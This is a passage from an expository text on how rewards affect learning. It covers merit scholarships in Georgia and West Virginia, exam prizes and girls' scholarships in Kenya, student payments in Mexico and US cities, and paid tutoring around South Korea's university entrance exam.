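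### Lighter loads in Georgia

In *Student Responses to Merit Scholarship Retention Rules* (2005), Cornwell, Lee and Mustard studied about 31,000 students who entered the University of Georgia, the state's leading public university, straight from high school between 1989 and 1997. Students from other states could not receive Georgia's HOPE scholarship, so the researchers used them as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate.

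| First-year students who | Georgians, before and after HOPE | Others, before and after HOPE | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in a full load | 82.2%, then 77.0% | 81.2%, then 81.2% | −4.2 points |
| Withdrew from a course | 26.1%, then 39.4% | 25.7%, then 33.7% | +4.2 points |
| Completed a full load | 64.2%, then 50.9% | 63.5%, then 58.8% | −6.0 points |

The estimates are smaller than the raw differences because they adjust for students' backgrounds and high schools. The average loss was also small, a little under one credit out of about 43, or roughly a fifth of a course. Over five years, these losses totaled about 3,100 courses.

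The timing suggests that HOPE was the cause. In 1993 the state excluded families with incomes above $66,000, and only 35% of Georgians entering the university had the scholarship. The state raised the income limit in 1994 and abolished it in 1995, after which almost all of them had it. The effect on withdrawals then more than doubled.

The students with the most reason to worry about the threshold changed their behaviour the most. Cornwell and colleagues used school grades and test scores to predict each student's first-year GPA. Among Georgians with a predicted GPA below 2.7, HOPE cut the share completing a full load by 12 percentage points and raised withdrawals by 11. Those predicted to get between 2.7 and 3.3 were about 8 points less likely to complete a full load, mostly because they signed up for fewer courses at the start. Students predicted to get at least 3.3, who had little risk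 of losing the scholarship, became about 8 points more likely to complete a full load, though this estimate is less certain.

Georgians also took more summer courses. The researchers compared the 1990 and 1995 entrants and found that HOPE added 1.4 credits in the first summer (a 63% increase) and 1.0 in the second (about 45%). Summer marking was apparently more generous. Before HOPE, first-year students' grades averaged 2.89 in summer courses and 2.57 in autumn ones, even though summer students had slightly lower entrance test scores.

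Some students who took lighter loads were only postponing work. HOPE led the 1995 entrants to complete 1.5 fewer credits in their first year but 2 more in their second, counting the summer in between. A comparison using all the entering classes did not show students making up the credits, so it is unclear whether HOPE delayed their degrees.

Surprisingly, the scholarship affected course choices at a university where most families were fairly well off. Cornwell and colleagues suggest that parents shared the savings with their children. Students admitted to accepting a car in return for giving up a private or out-of-state college, and car registrations in high-income counties rose with the number of HOPE recipients. Some of the pressure on these students to keep the scholarship may have come from their parents.

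### A student just below the threshold

Withdrawing from a course can be more attractive than studying for it, as an invented example shows. A Georgia student earned 14 grade points from five equally weighted autumn courses, an average of 2.8. This spring she expects 13 points from four courses and a C in the fifth, chemistry. HOPE requires a 3.0 average in May.

| What she does | Points | Courses counted | GPA | Keeps HOPE |
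|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes chemistry with a C | 29 | 10 | 2.9 | No |
| Finishes chemistry with a B | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Withdraws from chemistry | 27 | 9 | 3.0 | Yes |

Suppose next year's scholarship is worth $4,000. With her usual effort she has a 30% chance of a B, and another 50 hours of study would raise it to 80%. If the deadline for withdrawing has passed, those hours are worth $2,000 to her on average, or $40 an hour, which is a strong reason to study. If she can still withdraw, she can keep the whole $4,000 for certain and save the 50 hours. Staying and studying hard leaves a 20% chance of losing the money, an average cost of $800. She will stay only if

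V − E > (1 − p) × S

V is the value to the student of finishing chemistry, E is the effort it takes, p is her chance of a B and S is the scholarship. Without a scholarship, S is zero, so V only has to exceed E for her to stay enrolled. The $4,000 scholarship therefore encourages her to withdraw if she is allowed to, and otherwise to study.

A credit requirement gives her a much stronger reason to study for the B. If each course carries three credits and she also needs 30 credits for the year, withdrawing leaves her with 27 and no scholarship, unless she pays for a summer course. But she could have avoided the problem by choosing an easier course in January, since a B there would also give her 30 credits and a 3.0. The easier course need not even count towards her degree. WVU Hub, the student services office of West Virginia University, tells PROMISE students that not all 30 credits have to.

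### Avoiding science and engineering

Students in hard subjects have the most to gain from taking an easier course. According to Cornwell and colleagues, Thomas Dee and Linda Jackson found that among students who entered Georgia Tech in 1996, those in computing, engineering and science were more likely than others to lose their HOPE scholarships.

Across Georgia's public colleges, HOPE seems to have had little effect on how many new students chose a major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), but more effect on how many stayed in one. The share of graduates with a STEM degree fell by about 2.5 percentage points, or an eighth, mainly because more students who started in STEM switched to other subjects. The fall was steepest among students with good but unexceptional mathematics skills, who would probably have been near a B average in a STEM course.

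This evidence is weaker than the evidence on course loads. It mainly compares students who entered in 1990 and 1991 with those who entered in 1995 and 1996, and the fall appears only after an adjustment for entrance test scores. The adjustment is reasonable, because HOPE led more strong students to stay in the state, and they choose STEM more often. Even so, some students may have switched for reasons unrelated to grades, such as having less debt and therefore less need of an engineer's salary.

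*On Money and Motivation* (Scott-Clayton, 2011) found that West Virginia's scholarship had no effect on the share of students choosing science or mathematics when they entered college. Students may still have switched later, since Georgia's new students did not change their plans either. *PROMISE Scholarships* (2024), an entry in the encyclopedia e-WV, reports that state officials were re-examining the renewal rules because many students were reportedly avoiding difficult STEM courses. The entry gave the GPA required after the first year as 3.0, but the requirement is now 2.75.

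Georgia has addressed the problem more directly. Since autumn 2017, the state has added half a point to a B, C or D in an approved STEM course when it calculates a student's HOPE average. If chemistry is approved, the student in the example would have a 2.95 with a C. One more approved course with a B would bring her to the required 3.0. For the high school class of 2017 onwards, the state also requires four full credits in demanding subjects such as advanced mathematics, science or a foreign language, so students cannot qualify on easy courses alone.

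### The credit requirement in West Virginia

PROMISE had nearly the opposite effect on course loads. Among students who met the programme's entry standards, Scott-Clayton compared those who enrolled just before it began with those who enrolled just after. She also compared students who barely reached the required ACT score with students who barely missed it, since the two groups should be almost identical apart from the scholarship.

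| Outcome | Before-and-after comparison | Students near the ACT cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Credits in the first year | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| Credits over four years | +5.8 | +4.6 |
| GPA in the first year | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| GPA over four years | +0.04 (uncertain) | +0.10 |
| Degree within four years | +6.7 points | +9.4 points |
| Degree within five years | +3.7 points | +4.5 points |

In the before-and-after comparison, 27% of students finished a degree in four years and 51% in five before the scholarship, so it sped up graduation more than it increased the number of graduates.

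In each of the first three years, many students who would otherwise have attempted slightly fewer than the required 30 credits attempted 30 or just over. This bunching, as economists call it, is good evidence that students were responding to the rule, because nothing else makes 30 credits much more useful than 29. Scott-Clayton found no clear bunching in West Virginia's grades, which students cannot control as precisely as their course loads. In Georgia, the grades of first-year residents had developed a conspicuous peak at 3.0 by 1995, though somewhat stronger entrants may explain part of the improvement in grades.

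The fourth year provided a further test because students still received the money but could not renew the scholarship for a fifth year, whatever their credits or grades. The table shows, for each year, the effect on students who held the scholarship that year.

| Year of college | Completed at least 30 credits | Earned the required GPA that year |
|---|---|---|
| First | +25 points | +5 points |
| Second | +21 points | +8 points |
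| Third | +21 points | +6 points |
| Fourth | +8 points | −2 points (no clear effect) |

For the fourth year, the table uses the 3.0 GPA threshold that had applied in the third year. Students close to graduating may need fewer courses, which could explain some of the drop in credits. But only 60% of those who kept PROMISE for four years graduated on time, and only one in five did so without taking 30 credits in the final year. Being close to graduation also wouldn't explain why the effect on grades disappeared. If the scholarship had taught students to work harder or enjoy their subjects more, some of the improvement should have lasted.

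### Chasing grades and learning less

On this evidence, merit scholarships do make some students chase grades, mainly those in danger of losing the money. Georgia's strongest students had no need to, and they seem to have taken more courses. Unlike a scholarship won by exam rank, a threshold gives students who are safely above it no reason to compete for extra marks. The response also depends on what the scholarship requires: students cut their course loads in Georgia, which rewarded grades alone, but took more credits in West Virginia, which required credits as well. A large reward does not always change behaviour, however. Scott-Clayton cites an experiment at a Canadian university that offered students up to $5,000 for good grades and had essentially no overall effect in two years.

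Students who chase grades do not necessarily learn less. A student who takes four courses instead of five may learn those four better, and one who takes chemistry in the summer may learn as much as she would have in the autumn. A student who replaces chemistry with an easier subject gives up more, as in the multitask model, where a reward for one thing draws effort away from another. All three may end up with a higher GPA. The studies in both states measured credits, grades and degrees but did not include an audit test, so PROMISE's small improvement in GPA could reflect more study, easier courses or both.

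Students' high school records provide the nearest thing to an audit, since HOPE also required a B average in school. After it began, the school grades of Georgians entering the state university rose by 0.065 points more than those of students from elsewhere. Their SAT mathematics scores hardly changed in comparison, though their verbal scores rose by 9 points on a scale from 200 to 800. They had no more credits from Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses taken in school. The pattern is consistent with easier courses or more generous marking in schools, but it is weak evidence about Georgia's students as a whole because the university chose its entrants partly on these same scores.

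### Whether the money helped students finish

PROMISE was worth about $10,000 over four years to students who initially qualified, and some may have graduated simply because they could afford to. In the before-and-after comparison, recipients earned about $10 a week less from school-year jobs, a drop of just over 10%, which may have left them more time to study. They also borrowed less.

Two of Scott-Clayton's findings suggest that money was not the main reason for the faster progress. The effects faded in the fourth year while the payments continued, and they were no larger among students who received Pell Grants, the federal grants for poorer students. The second finding is weaker evidence, because a family just above the income limit for a Pell Grant may also struggle to pay tuition.

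Georgia offers better evidence that the money itself helps. Carruthers and Ozek (2013) describe the course withdrawals there as strategic, yet the economist Susan Dynarski estimated that HOPE and a similar scholarship in Arkansas raised the share of college students who finished a degree by 3 to 5 percentage points. That is close to PROMISE's effect after five years, even though HOPE had no credit requirement. Perhaps free tuition, combined with some pressure to keep grades up, helps students finish, and a credit requirement mainly makes them finish sooner. But later estimates covering more states showed no effect on completion, so the benefit in Georgia is uncertain.

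West Virginia's five-year figure is uncertain too, because PROMISE persuaded some good students to stay in the state when they would otherwise have left. Scott-Clayton estimated that these students made up at most 6% of those eligible. When she removed the 6% with the most credits, a deliberately harsh test, the effect on four-year graduation fell from 6.7 to 4.5 percentage points and the effect on five-year graduation almost disappeared. Losing the scholarship may also have harmed students. About a quarter of the first recipients lost PROMISE after one year and about half lost it before their fourth year, and Carruthers and Ozek noted that researchers knew little about what happened to such students afterwards.

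## Prizes for exam results in Kenya

The scholarship studies did not include an audit test, so they could not show whether students learned more. Two trials in western Kenya come closer to an answer. One rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results, and the other rewarded girls for their own. Researchers randomly chose which schools would have prizes, so better schools are unlikely to explain the gains. They also examined scores on tests that had no prizes.

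A Dutch charity, ICS, ran both programmes in the neighbouring districts of Busia and Teso. Kenyan children spend eight years in primary school, and places in secondary school depend on a national exam at the end. From grade 4 they also take yearly district exams, which cost families a dollar or two. Both programmes based their prizes on these district exams, which outside monitors supervise.

| | Teachers' prizes, 1998–99 | Girls' scholarships, 2001–02 |
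|---|---|---|
| Prize | A suit or household goods, worth $26 to $51 | $19.20 a year for two years, with a public ceremony |
| Who could win | All teachers of grades 4–8 in a winning school | Girls in grade 6 |
| How to win | A high or much improved average for the school | A score in the top 15% of girls in the district's programme schools |
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 64 with scholarships, 63 without |

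The prizes were large relative to local incomes. The teachers' prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary, and a scholarship was worth about $38 when Kenya's income per person was around $400 a year.

### Prizes for teachers

Teachers in these districts missed about one school day in five, and many who came to school drank tea in the staff room during lessons. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) found that the prizes had no measurable effect on either habit. The prizes did lead teachers to do other things that raised their chances of winning.

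To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exam, ICS counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It gave those who missed the exam 15 marks out of 100 in each of six subjects and zero in English, an average of 12.9. In the second year, schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher under this formula than schools without.

Most of that gain came from attendance at the exam. Pupils who took it averaged 38 marks, so a school gained about 25 marks by persuading a typical absent pupil to sit it. The share of pupils taking the exam rose by 7 percentage points. Marks rose by 1.66 among those who took it, who made up 59% of pupils. Since one standard deviation was 12.2 marks, the gain was roughly

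(25.1 × 0.07 + 1.66 × 0.59) ÷ 12.2 = 0.14 + 0.08

About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from extra pupils taking the exam and a third from higher marks. The extra pupils were already enrolled, and the dropout rate did not change.

Some of the higher marks probably reflected exam technique. Head teachers reported more "preps", extra sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, where teachers tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. On the harder part of a separate English test, pupils in prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better on multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points better on questions that needed a written answer, though the second difference could be due to chance. Official exam marks rose most in geography, history and Christian religion, a single subject that arguably needs the most memorising. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed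 said they were setting more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no increase.

ICS also gave pupils its own tests, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year, when most questions on these tests required written answers, pupils in prize schools did no better on them than other pupils (−0.02 SD), although they were 0.14 SD ahead on the official exam. A year after the prizes ended, the gain in scores under the prize formula had disappeared, and the lead in exam marks had shrunk to 0.08 SD, a difference that could be due to chance.

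Cheating seems to have contributed little to the results. Teachers at one school got the outside monitors to help pupils cheat, and ICS disqualified the school for that year. Glewwe and colleagues searched the answer sheets for suspicious runs of identical answers, using the method Jacob and Levitt developed in Chicago, and found little sign of them. The prizes had a similar effect on the national leaving exam, which the authorities guarded more closely.

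### Scholarships for girls

The girls' scholarships had broader effects. *Incentives to Learn* (Kremer, Miguel and Thornton, 2009) found that girls in schools with scholarships scored 0.19 SD higher than girls in the comparison schools, equivalent to about a fifth of a year of primary schooling. In Busia the gain was 0.27 SD.

Girls in the weaker half of the Busia sample seem to have improved by about 0.2 SD, although the estimates are imprecise. They improved despite having little chance of a prize. Only 15% of girls could win, and just 3% of those in the weakest quarter and 5% of those in the next quarter did. Boys in Busia, who could not win at all, improved by about 0.15 SD.

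The most likely explanation is that teachers came to work more often. Teacher attendance in Busia rose by 7 percentage points, which cut absences roughly in half and helped everyone in the class. One teacher recalled that parents began to "ask teachers to work hard" so that their daughters could win. Kremer and colleagues used results from a study in India to calculate that better attendance could explain almost half of the girls' gain and nearly all of the boys'. Their calculation assumes that attendance improved mostly among teachers with a grade 6 class, which they could not check. The rest of the girls' gain probably came from their own effort, and girls in Busia also missed fewer days of school.

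A year later, when the first group of girls could no longer win a scholarship, those in Busia were still 0.24 SD ahead. The lead remained when Kremer and colleagues excluded the winners. Cramming for one exam is unlikely to have such a lasting effect, but the later exam had much the same format, so general exam technique could still have helped.

A follow-up makes that explanation less likely. In *Education as Liberation?*, Friedman, Kremer and colleagues (2016) traced the Busia girls four to five years after the competition, when they were 17 to 21. Interviewers gave them short tests of English and Swahili vocabulary, arithmetic, reading and spatial reasoning. The tests carried no prize, and the women had no reason to have prepared for them. Those from the scholarship schools scored 0.21 SD higher on average. The gain was only slightly smaller among those who had started with little chance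 of a scholarship.

Secondary school may explain some of that advantage, but probably not all of it. About 30% of the comparison group had attended secondary school, and the programme raised that share by 8.7 percentage points. For this increase to explain the whole gain, attending would have had to raise each additional woman's score by about 2.4 standard deviations. The girls were also already ahead before they left primary school.

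Kremer and colleagues also looked for unwelcome side effects. Girls in scholarship schools were no more likely than other girls to go to extra coaching, which about 40% of girls had done in the previous two days. Some psychologists argue that rewards make people enjoy an activity less, so the researchers asked pupils to choose between school activities and alternatives such as sports or fetching water. Pupils chose school activities about 72% of the time, whether or not scholarships were on offer.

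The evidence that students did not cheat is less direct. The monitors recorded no cases in any school in the study, but monitors can miss copying or take part in it, as those at the disqualified school had done. The gains a year later and on the interviewers' tests are more convincing, because copying answers in 2001 would not have helped anyone in 2006.

### Schools that left the trial

All the clear gains were in Busia. In June 2001 lightning struck a primary school in Teso, killing seven pupils and injuring 27. The school was not in the scholarship programme, but ICS had worked there on another project, and some people connected the charity with the lightning. Five of the 58 Teso schools left the trial, as did one school in Busia with many Teso families. One girl in Teso who won a scholarship later refused it.

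Of the six schools that left, three had offered scholarships and three were comparison schools, but the pupils who remained were not balanced between the two groups. In the first year, 62% of girls in Teso's scholarship schools took the exam, compared with 76% in its comparison schools, and the difference was about as large among girls with good earlier scores. Losing strong pupils mainly from the scholarship schools would make the programme look less effective than it was.

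To find out how much this could matter, Kremer and colleagues removed enough pupils from the group with more test-takers to make the two rates equal. They did the calculation twice, first removing the highest scorers and then the lowest. The effect in Teso could have been anywhere from −0.17 to +0.23 SD, before allowing for sampling error. In Busia, where similar shares of both groups took the exam, the adjustment made no difference.

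The programme may also have worked less well in Teso. Among the second group of girls, who took the exam at similar rates in both kinds of school, the estimated gain was 0.04 SD. In interviews, 90% of Busia teachers described parents as positive about the scholarships, compared with 58% of Teso teachers. If parents' pressure on teachers produced much of the gain in Busia, weaker support from parents would have made the gain in Teso smaller.

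### Why the scholarships seem to have produced more learning

The table compares the two programmes. The scholarship results are for girls, except that teacher attendance covers whole schools.

| | Teachers' prizes | Scholarships, both districts | Scholarships, Busia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the rewarded exam (SD) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gain a year after the reward (SD) | 0.08 (uncertain) | 0.12 (uncertain) | 0.24 |
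| Gain on separate tests with no reward (SD) | −0.02 | Not measured | 0.21 |
| Change in teacher attendance | +0.2 points (no clear effect) | +4.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Extra coaching | More sessions | No increase | No increase |

Kremer and colleagues found that, with Busia and Teso combined, the programmes were almost equally cost-effective at raising exam scores. The difference between them showed up only in the separate tests and the visits to schools.

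One reason is that teachers had easier ways to win prizes than coming to school every day. A teacher who did so would make all the extra effort himself, while any benefit to the school's average would be small and shared with the other staff. Getting one more pupil in a hundred to take the exam raised the school's average as much as adding 0.4 marks to the score of every pupil already taking it. Preps took up teachers' time, but they may have been an efficient way to raise marks. In a non-experimental comparison of schools, Glewwe and colleagues found that scores were much more strongly correlated with preps than with teacher attendance.

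A girl competing for a scholarship could study, come to school and get her parents involved. She gained nothing from getting her classmates to take the exam, and she couldn't organise prep sessions. Her teachers had no prize of their own to give them a reason to hold more. Parents can easily find out whether a teacher is in the classroom, even if they can't judge how well he explains fractions. They therefore pressed teachers to show up, which would help pupils learn.

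Both programmes used district exams with outside monitors, so exam security does not explain much of the difference between them. That security probably made cheating hard enough that most people looked for other ways to win.

The comparison has weaknesses. The trials took place in different years and schools, and the teachers' prizes covered five grades instead of one. With both districts included, the gains a year after the reward were 0.12 and 0.08 SD, too close to tell apart. The teachers' programme may also have had a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect. There is good evidence that girls in Busia learned more, but the explanation of why teachers' prizes did less is more speculative, and Kremer and colleagues call a definitive one "elusive".

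Rewards for teachers can also produce gains beyond the rewarded tests. Glewwe and colleagues describe a trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, who paid teachers for improvements in test scores. As in Kenya, attendance did not improve and teachers did more exam preparation. But pupils also did better in subjects that carried no reward and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. Some of those questions were multiple choice, so better test-taking technique may have contributed.

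### Trying harder on the day

A reward can raise a score without extra studying, because students may concentrate harder during the test. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Measuring Success in Education* by surprising high school students in the United States and Shanghai with an offer of money just before a test. The students had no time to prepare, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

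The 25-minute test had 25 mathematics questions from the international PISA tests. American students in the paid group received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills and lost a dollar for each wrong or missing answer. Paid students in Shanghai got the equivalent in Chinese money. In an earlier version of the study, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) report results for 447 American and 280 Shanghai students. The money raised American scores by about one and a half questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 SD. The paid American students attempted more questions, especially near the end, and got more of them right. Scores in Shanghai did not change, presumably because students there were already trying hard.

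The American gain is about as large as the gain from the Kenyan scholarships. If Kremer and colleagues had tested girls only on the day of the competition, they could not have ruled out that the scholarships merely made girls try harder in the exam. The gains in Busia after the competition are much harder to explain by extra effort on exam day.

The American result also suggests that low effort on an audit test could hide a real gain of about 0.2 SD. But the experiment covered only a few schools in each country, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

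### Copying in Mexico

*Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers* (Behrman, Parker and colleagues, 2015) reports on a trial called ALI in 88 Mexican high schools with more than 40,000 students. The researchers had to separate learning from both effort and copying. For three years, some schools paid students for their results on a yearly mathematics test, some paid mathematics teachers, some paid students and all staff, and a comparison group paid nobody. A student who rose from the lowest of four levels to the highest in a year could earn 15,000 pesos, then about $1,360.

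The payment rules gave students a reason to do badly on purpose. A student who started high school at the second level and stayed there for two years would earn 2,500 pesos. If she dropped to the lowest level in the first year and recovered in the second, she would earn 4,000. The researchers noticed this but kept the rules, partly because students could not be sure how well they would do the following year.

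Copying was a bigger problem. A statistician looked for pairs of students whose answers matched more often than chance would produce, given the difficulty of the questions and each student's ability (Behrman, Parker and colleagues, 2012, working-paper version). The researchers treated the student with the weaker earlier record as the copier. In the comparison schools, 2 to 6% of students seemed to have copied, depending on the grade and year. Among eleventh graders in the final year, the figure reached 20% where only students earned money and 24% where both students and staff did. These are upper estimates because the method was set to catch as many copiers as possible.

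Each classroom had a monitor from outside the school, but the monitors did not stop students from copying. According to an American Economic Association summary of a later study of the same trial, cheating occurred in most classrooms and was significantly more common where students could earn money. Behrman and colleagues found that paying only teachers did not increase copying. They also found no evidence that teachers cheated, possibly because teachers did not handle the tests.

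To remove the effect of copying, the researchers replaced each copier's score with the score that similar students in comparison schools would have got. This treats copiers as if they had learned nothing extra from the programme. The table shows the adjusted results for students who entered tenth grade in 2008.

| Who could earn money | Gain in grade 10 (SD) | Gain in grade 11 (SD) | Gain in grade 12 (SD) |
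|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics teachers | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Students and staff | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Paying teachers alone had almost no effect, but paying both teachers and students had a larger effect than paying students alone. Behrman and colleagues suggest that teachers' extra work makes a difference only when students have a reason to do more than the minimum. The Kenyan scholarships fit this explanation, since teachers came to school more often when their pupils could win one.

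The gains in Mexico may partly reflect extra effort on test day, because students in the comparison schools had nothing at stake. The harshest correction treats the whole gain from paying students alone as test-day effort and subtracts it from the gain in schools that paid both students and staff. That leaves a gain of 0.17 to 0.34 SD in the final year, depending on the grade. In surveys, students who could earn money also reported spending more time on mathematics and no less on other subjects, which suggests that the payments led to real study.

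Results were less favourable on a national mathematics test that carried no ALI payment. In the final year, twelfth graders in schools that paid only students scored 0.19 SD below the comparison group. Those in schools that paid everyone scored 0.18 SD above it, but that difference could be due to chance. The national test covered different material, which may explain these results, or students may have saved their effort for the paid test a few months later. Even so, the trial provides weaker evidence of general mathematical learning than its large gains suggest.

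### Paying American students to read or to score well

Some trials pay students for work that should lead to learning, rather than for scores. The economist Roland Fryer tried both approaches in American city schools. Second graders in Dallas earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short quiz on it. Fourth and seventh graders in New York earned money for their results on ten tests during the year. Ninth graders in Chicago earned money every five weeks for their course grades.

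Fryer (2010), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, first concluded that paying students for work raised achievement while paying them for results did not. He suggested that students were excited about the money but did not know how to raise their scores. A child offered $2 to read a book knows what to do, but a child offered money for a better test score may not.

The published article, Fryer (2011), was more cautious, reporting no clear effect on state test scores in any of the three cities, except among English-speaking students in Dallas. The trials were too small to rule out gains that would have justified the cost. A fourth programme, in Washington, paid for attendance, behaviour, homework, interim tests and wearing uniform (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016, *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*). Behrman and colleagues describe its early results as promising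 but statistically uncertain. Fryer and Allan (2011) reviewed experiments in five cities and still favoured paying for work, which had produced modest gains.

In Chicago, payments raised course grades but had no detectable effect on test scores, according to Behrman and colleagues' summary. This is similar to what people worry will happen with college scholarships that depend on grades. Students may have handed in more work without learning much from it, or learned things the test did not cover.

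Fryer's explanation cannot apply everywhere, because girls in Busia responded to a reward for results. Perhaps they didn't need to know how to raise their scores, because their parents knew to insist that teachers turn up. American students whose teachers already turned up would have had less to gain from such pressure.

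## Paid tutoring and the university entrance exam in South Korea

Kenyan parents who wanted their daughters to win a scholarship put pressure on schoolteachers, whereas South Korean parents mostly pay for extra teaching. Three-quarters of South Korean schoolchildren have paid lessons outside school, and for older pupils the main purpose is usually a place at a good university. Much of the competition for those places depends on one exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), or *suneung* in Korean. Governments have tried for decades to limit the tutoring, and in autumn 2026 they also had to deal with candidates who took AI devices into exam halls.

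### What the exam decides

About half a million people take the CSAT each November. It lasts eight hours and covers Korean, mathematics, English, Korean history and elective subjects, almost entirely through multiple-choice questions. Universities fill about a fifth of their places mainly on CSAT scores, and the leading ones in Seoul fill about two-fifths that way. Universities choose most of their other students on school records, essays and interviews, but often require a minimum CSAT grade.

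*South Korea rocked by AI exam cheating* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) describes how the country changes its routines for the exam. Airports reschedule take-offs and landings, the stock market opens an hour late, and the army suspends artillery fire. Candidates who do badly must wait a year to retake the exam, and many do. About three in ten candidates have already left school.

Grades in Korean, mathematics and the science and social studies electives depend on rank. The top 4% of candidates get grade 1, the next 7% get grade 2, and so on down to grade 9. If everyone learns more mathematics one year, the same share of candidates will still get each grade. But in English, anyone with at least 90 marks out of 100 gets grade 1.

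### What families spend

Families spent 27.5 trillion won (about $19 billion) on private tutoring in 2025, according to the latest official survey, reported in The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won on Private* (2026). Among primary, middle and high school pupils, 75.7% had tutoring, and the average was 7.1 hours a week. Spending averaged 458,000 won a month (about $320) across all pupils and 604,000 won among those who had it.

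Not all of this is exam preparation. 교육부's *2024년 초중고사교육비조사 결과* (2025), the education ministry's release on the previous survey, defines private tutoring to include music, art and sport as well as school subjects. The definition covers private academies (*hagwon*), tutors at home, workbooks with visiting teachers and online courses, but excludes after-school classes run by schools. The survey covers only schoolchildren, so it also misses people who have left school and are preparing to retake the CSAT.

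Richer families buy more. The last row of the table divides average spending by the share of pupils who had tutoring.

| | Household income under 3 million won a month | Household income of 8 million won a month or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly spending, all pupils | 192,000 won | 662,000 won |
| Share of pupils with tutoring | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Change in that share since 2024 | −5.3 points | −2.6 points |
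| Average monthly spending, tutored pupils | About 364,000 won | About 780,000 won |

Between 2017 and 2024, total spending on paid tutoring rose from about 18.7 trillion won to more than 29 trillion, while the number of pupils fell from 5.73 million to 5.13 million, according to *데이터로 보는 사교육* (김, 2025), a briefing from the National Assembly Library. Spending per pupil therefore rose by almost three-quarters, before adjusting for inflation.

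Total spending on tutoring fell by 5.7% in 2025, its first fall since 2020. An education ministry official quoted by The Asia Business Daily credited after-school classes and the exam lectures of EBS, the public educational broadcaster. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations argued instead that stagnant incomes had pushed families to their financial limit, as The Financial News (2026) reports. The share of pupils with tutoring fell twice as far in the poorest households as in the richest, which fits the federation's argument but would also have happened if cheap after-school classes appealed most to poorer families. Pupils who kept their tutoring spent 2% more than the year before, roughly in line with inflation.

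### The contest for rank

An invented example shows why families buy so much tutoring even if it teaches little. The Kims' daughter and the Parks' daughter are equally good students competing for the last place at a university. The place is worth 20 million won to either family, and a year of tutoring costs 5 million. Each girl has a 50% chance if both or neither have tutoring, but if only one does, her chance is 90%. The table shows each family's expected gain, in millions of won, after paying for any tutoring.

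| | Parks buy no tutoring | Parks buy tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Kims buy no tutoring | Kims 10, Parks 10 | Kims 2, Parks 13 |
| Kims buy tutoring | Kims 13, Parks 2 | Kims 5, Parks 5 |

The Kims are 3 million won better off with tutoring, whatever the Parks do. The same is true for the Parks, so both families buy it, and each can expect 5 million won instead of the 10 million they could expect if neither did. The girls have equal chances again, and the university still admits one of them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

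So far the example assumes that the girls learn nothing useful from their tutors. Let L be the value of what each girl learns, in millions of won. A 40-point better chance of the place is worth 8 million, so a family buys tutoring if

L + 8 > 5

but the two families together come out ahead only if L is greater than 5. Learning is the only return that one family does not take from the other. Lessons that teach nothing will sell, and so will lessons with an L of −2, perhaps because they leave a girl too tired to follow her classes the next morning. Tiredness is common among Korean teenagers. *한국 교육의 고비용ㆍ고부담 양상과 AI의 활용 가능* (2026), an article from the Korea Labor Institute, cites a survey in which 46.7% of high school students slept less than six hours a night, though tutoring is only one possible cause.

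If the Parks cannot afford tutoring, the Kims' daughter will probably get the place, although she is no better a student. In Spence's model, a certificate is informative because stronger candidates can earn it more easily. Tutoring weakens this link between ability and ease, because a fee of 5 million won is a smaller sacrifice for a rich family than for a poor one.

These pupils are closer to score-maximisers than to effort-savers, who would not add seven hours of lessons to the school week.

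### How much tutoring teaches

Comparing tutored pupils with others is a poor way to measure the effect of tutoring. Ambitious families buy more tutoring, which makes it look more effective than it is, but some parents hire a tutor because their child is failing, which makes it look less effective.

The economist Changhui Kang tried to get around this problem in a 2007 study by using birth order. Korean parents spend more on tutoring for first-born children, so he compared first-borns with other children to estimate how much the extra spending improves academic performance. He found a modest effect. Parents may also favour first-borns in other ways, in which case the true effect would be even smaller. In 2013, Deockhyun Ryu and Kang studied the question again, using data on middle school pupils and several methods that rely on different assumptions. They again found a modest effect at most.

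Yet randomised trials, mostly in the United States, show that students can learn a great deal from tutoring. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020) reviewed 96 of them and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. In a trial in Chicago high schools, Jonathan Guryan and colleagues (2023) gave students daily mathematics lessons, with two students to each tutor. Mathematics scores rose by 0.18 to 0.40 standard deviations, and grades also improved.

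Several differences could explain the gap. The Chicago tutors had two students at a time, while many Korean academies teach whole classes. Researchers often choose children for trials who have fallen behind and have a lot to gain. A Korean pupil who already studies every evening probably learns less from another hour than a child who studies little. Untutored pupils in Korea may also study hard alone, which would shrink the difference between them and tutored pupils.

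Korean pupils do know a lot. In the 2022 round of the international PISA tests, they averaged 527 in mathematics, compared with 472 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Korea Labor Institute article also reports that they spend 3.6 hours a week in private tutoring, compared with an OECD average of 0.6, but less time than average on regular lessons and homework. Academies may therefore be teaching some of what children elsewhere learn in school, and an international comparison cannot show how much of the high score is due to the academies.

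In a government survey, 81.2% of South Korean five-year-olds had some tutoring, long before they would sit the CSAT. A Korean childcare policy institute found that tutoring children below school age had minimal effects on achievement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Childcare Policy Institute "Minimal Academic Achievement Effects of Private Education for Infants"*.

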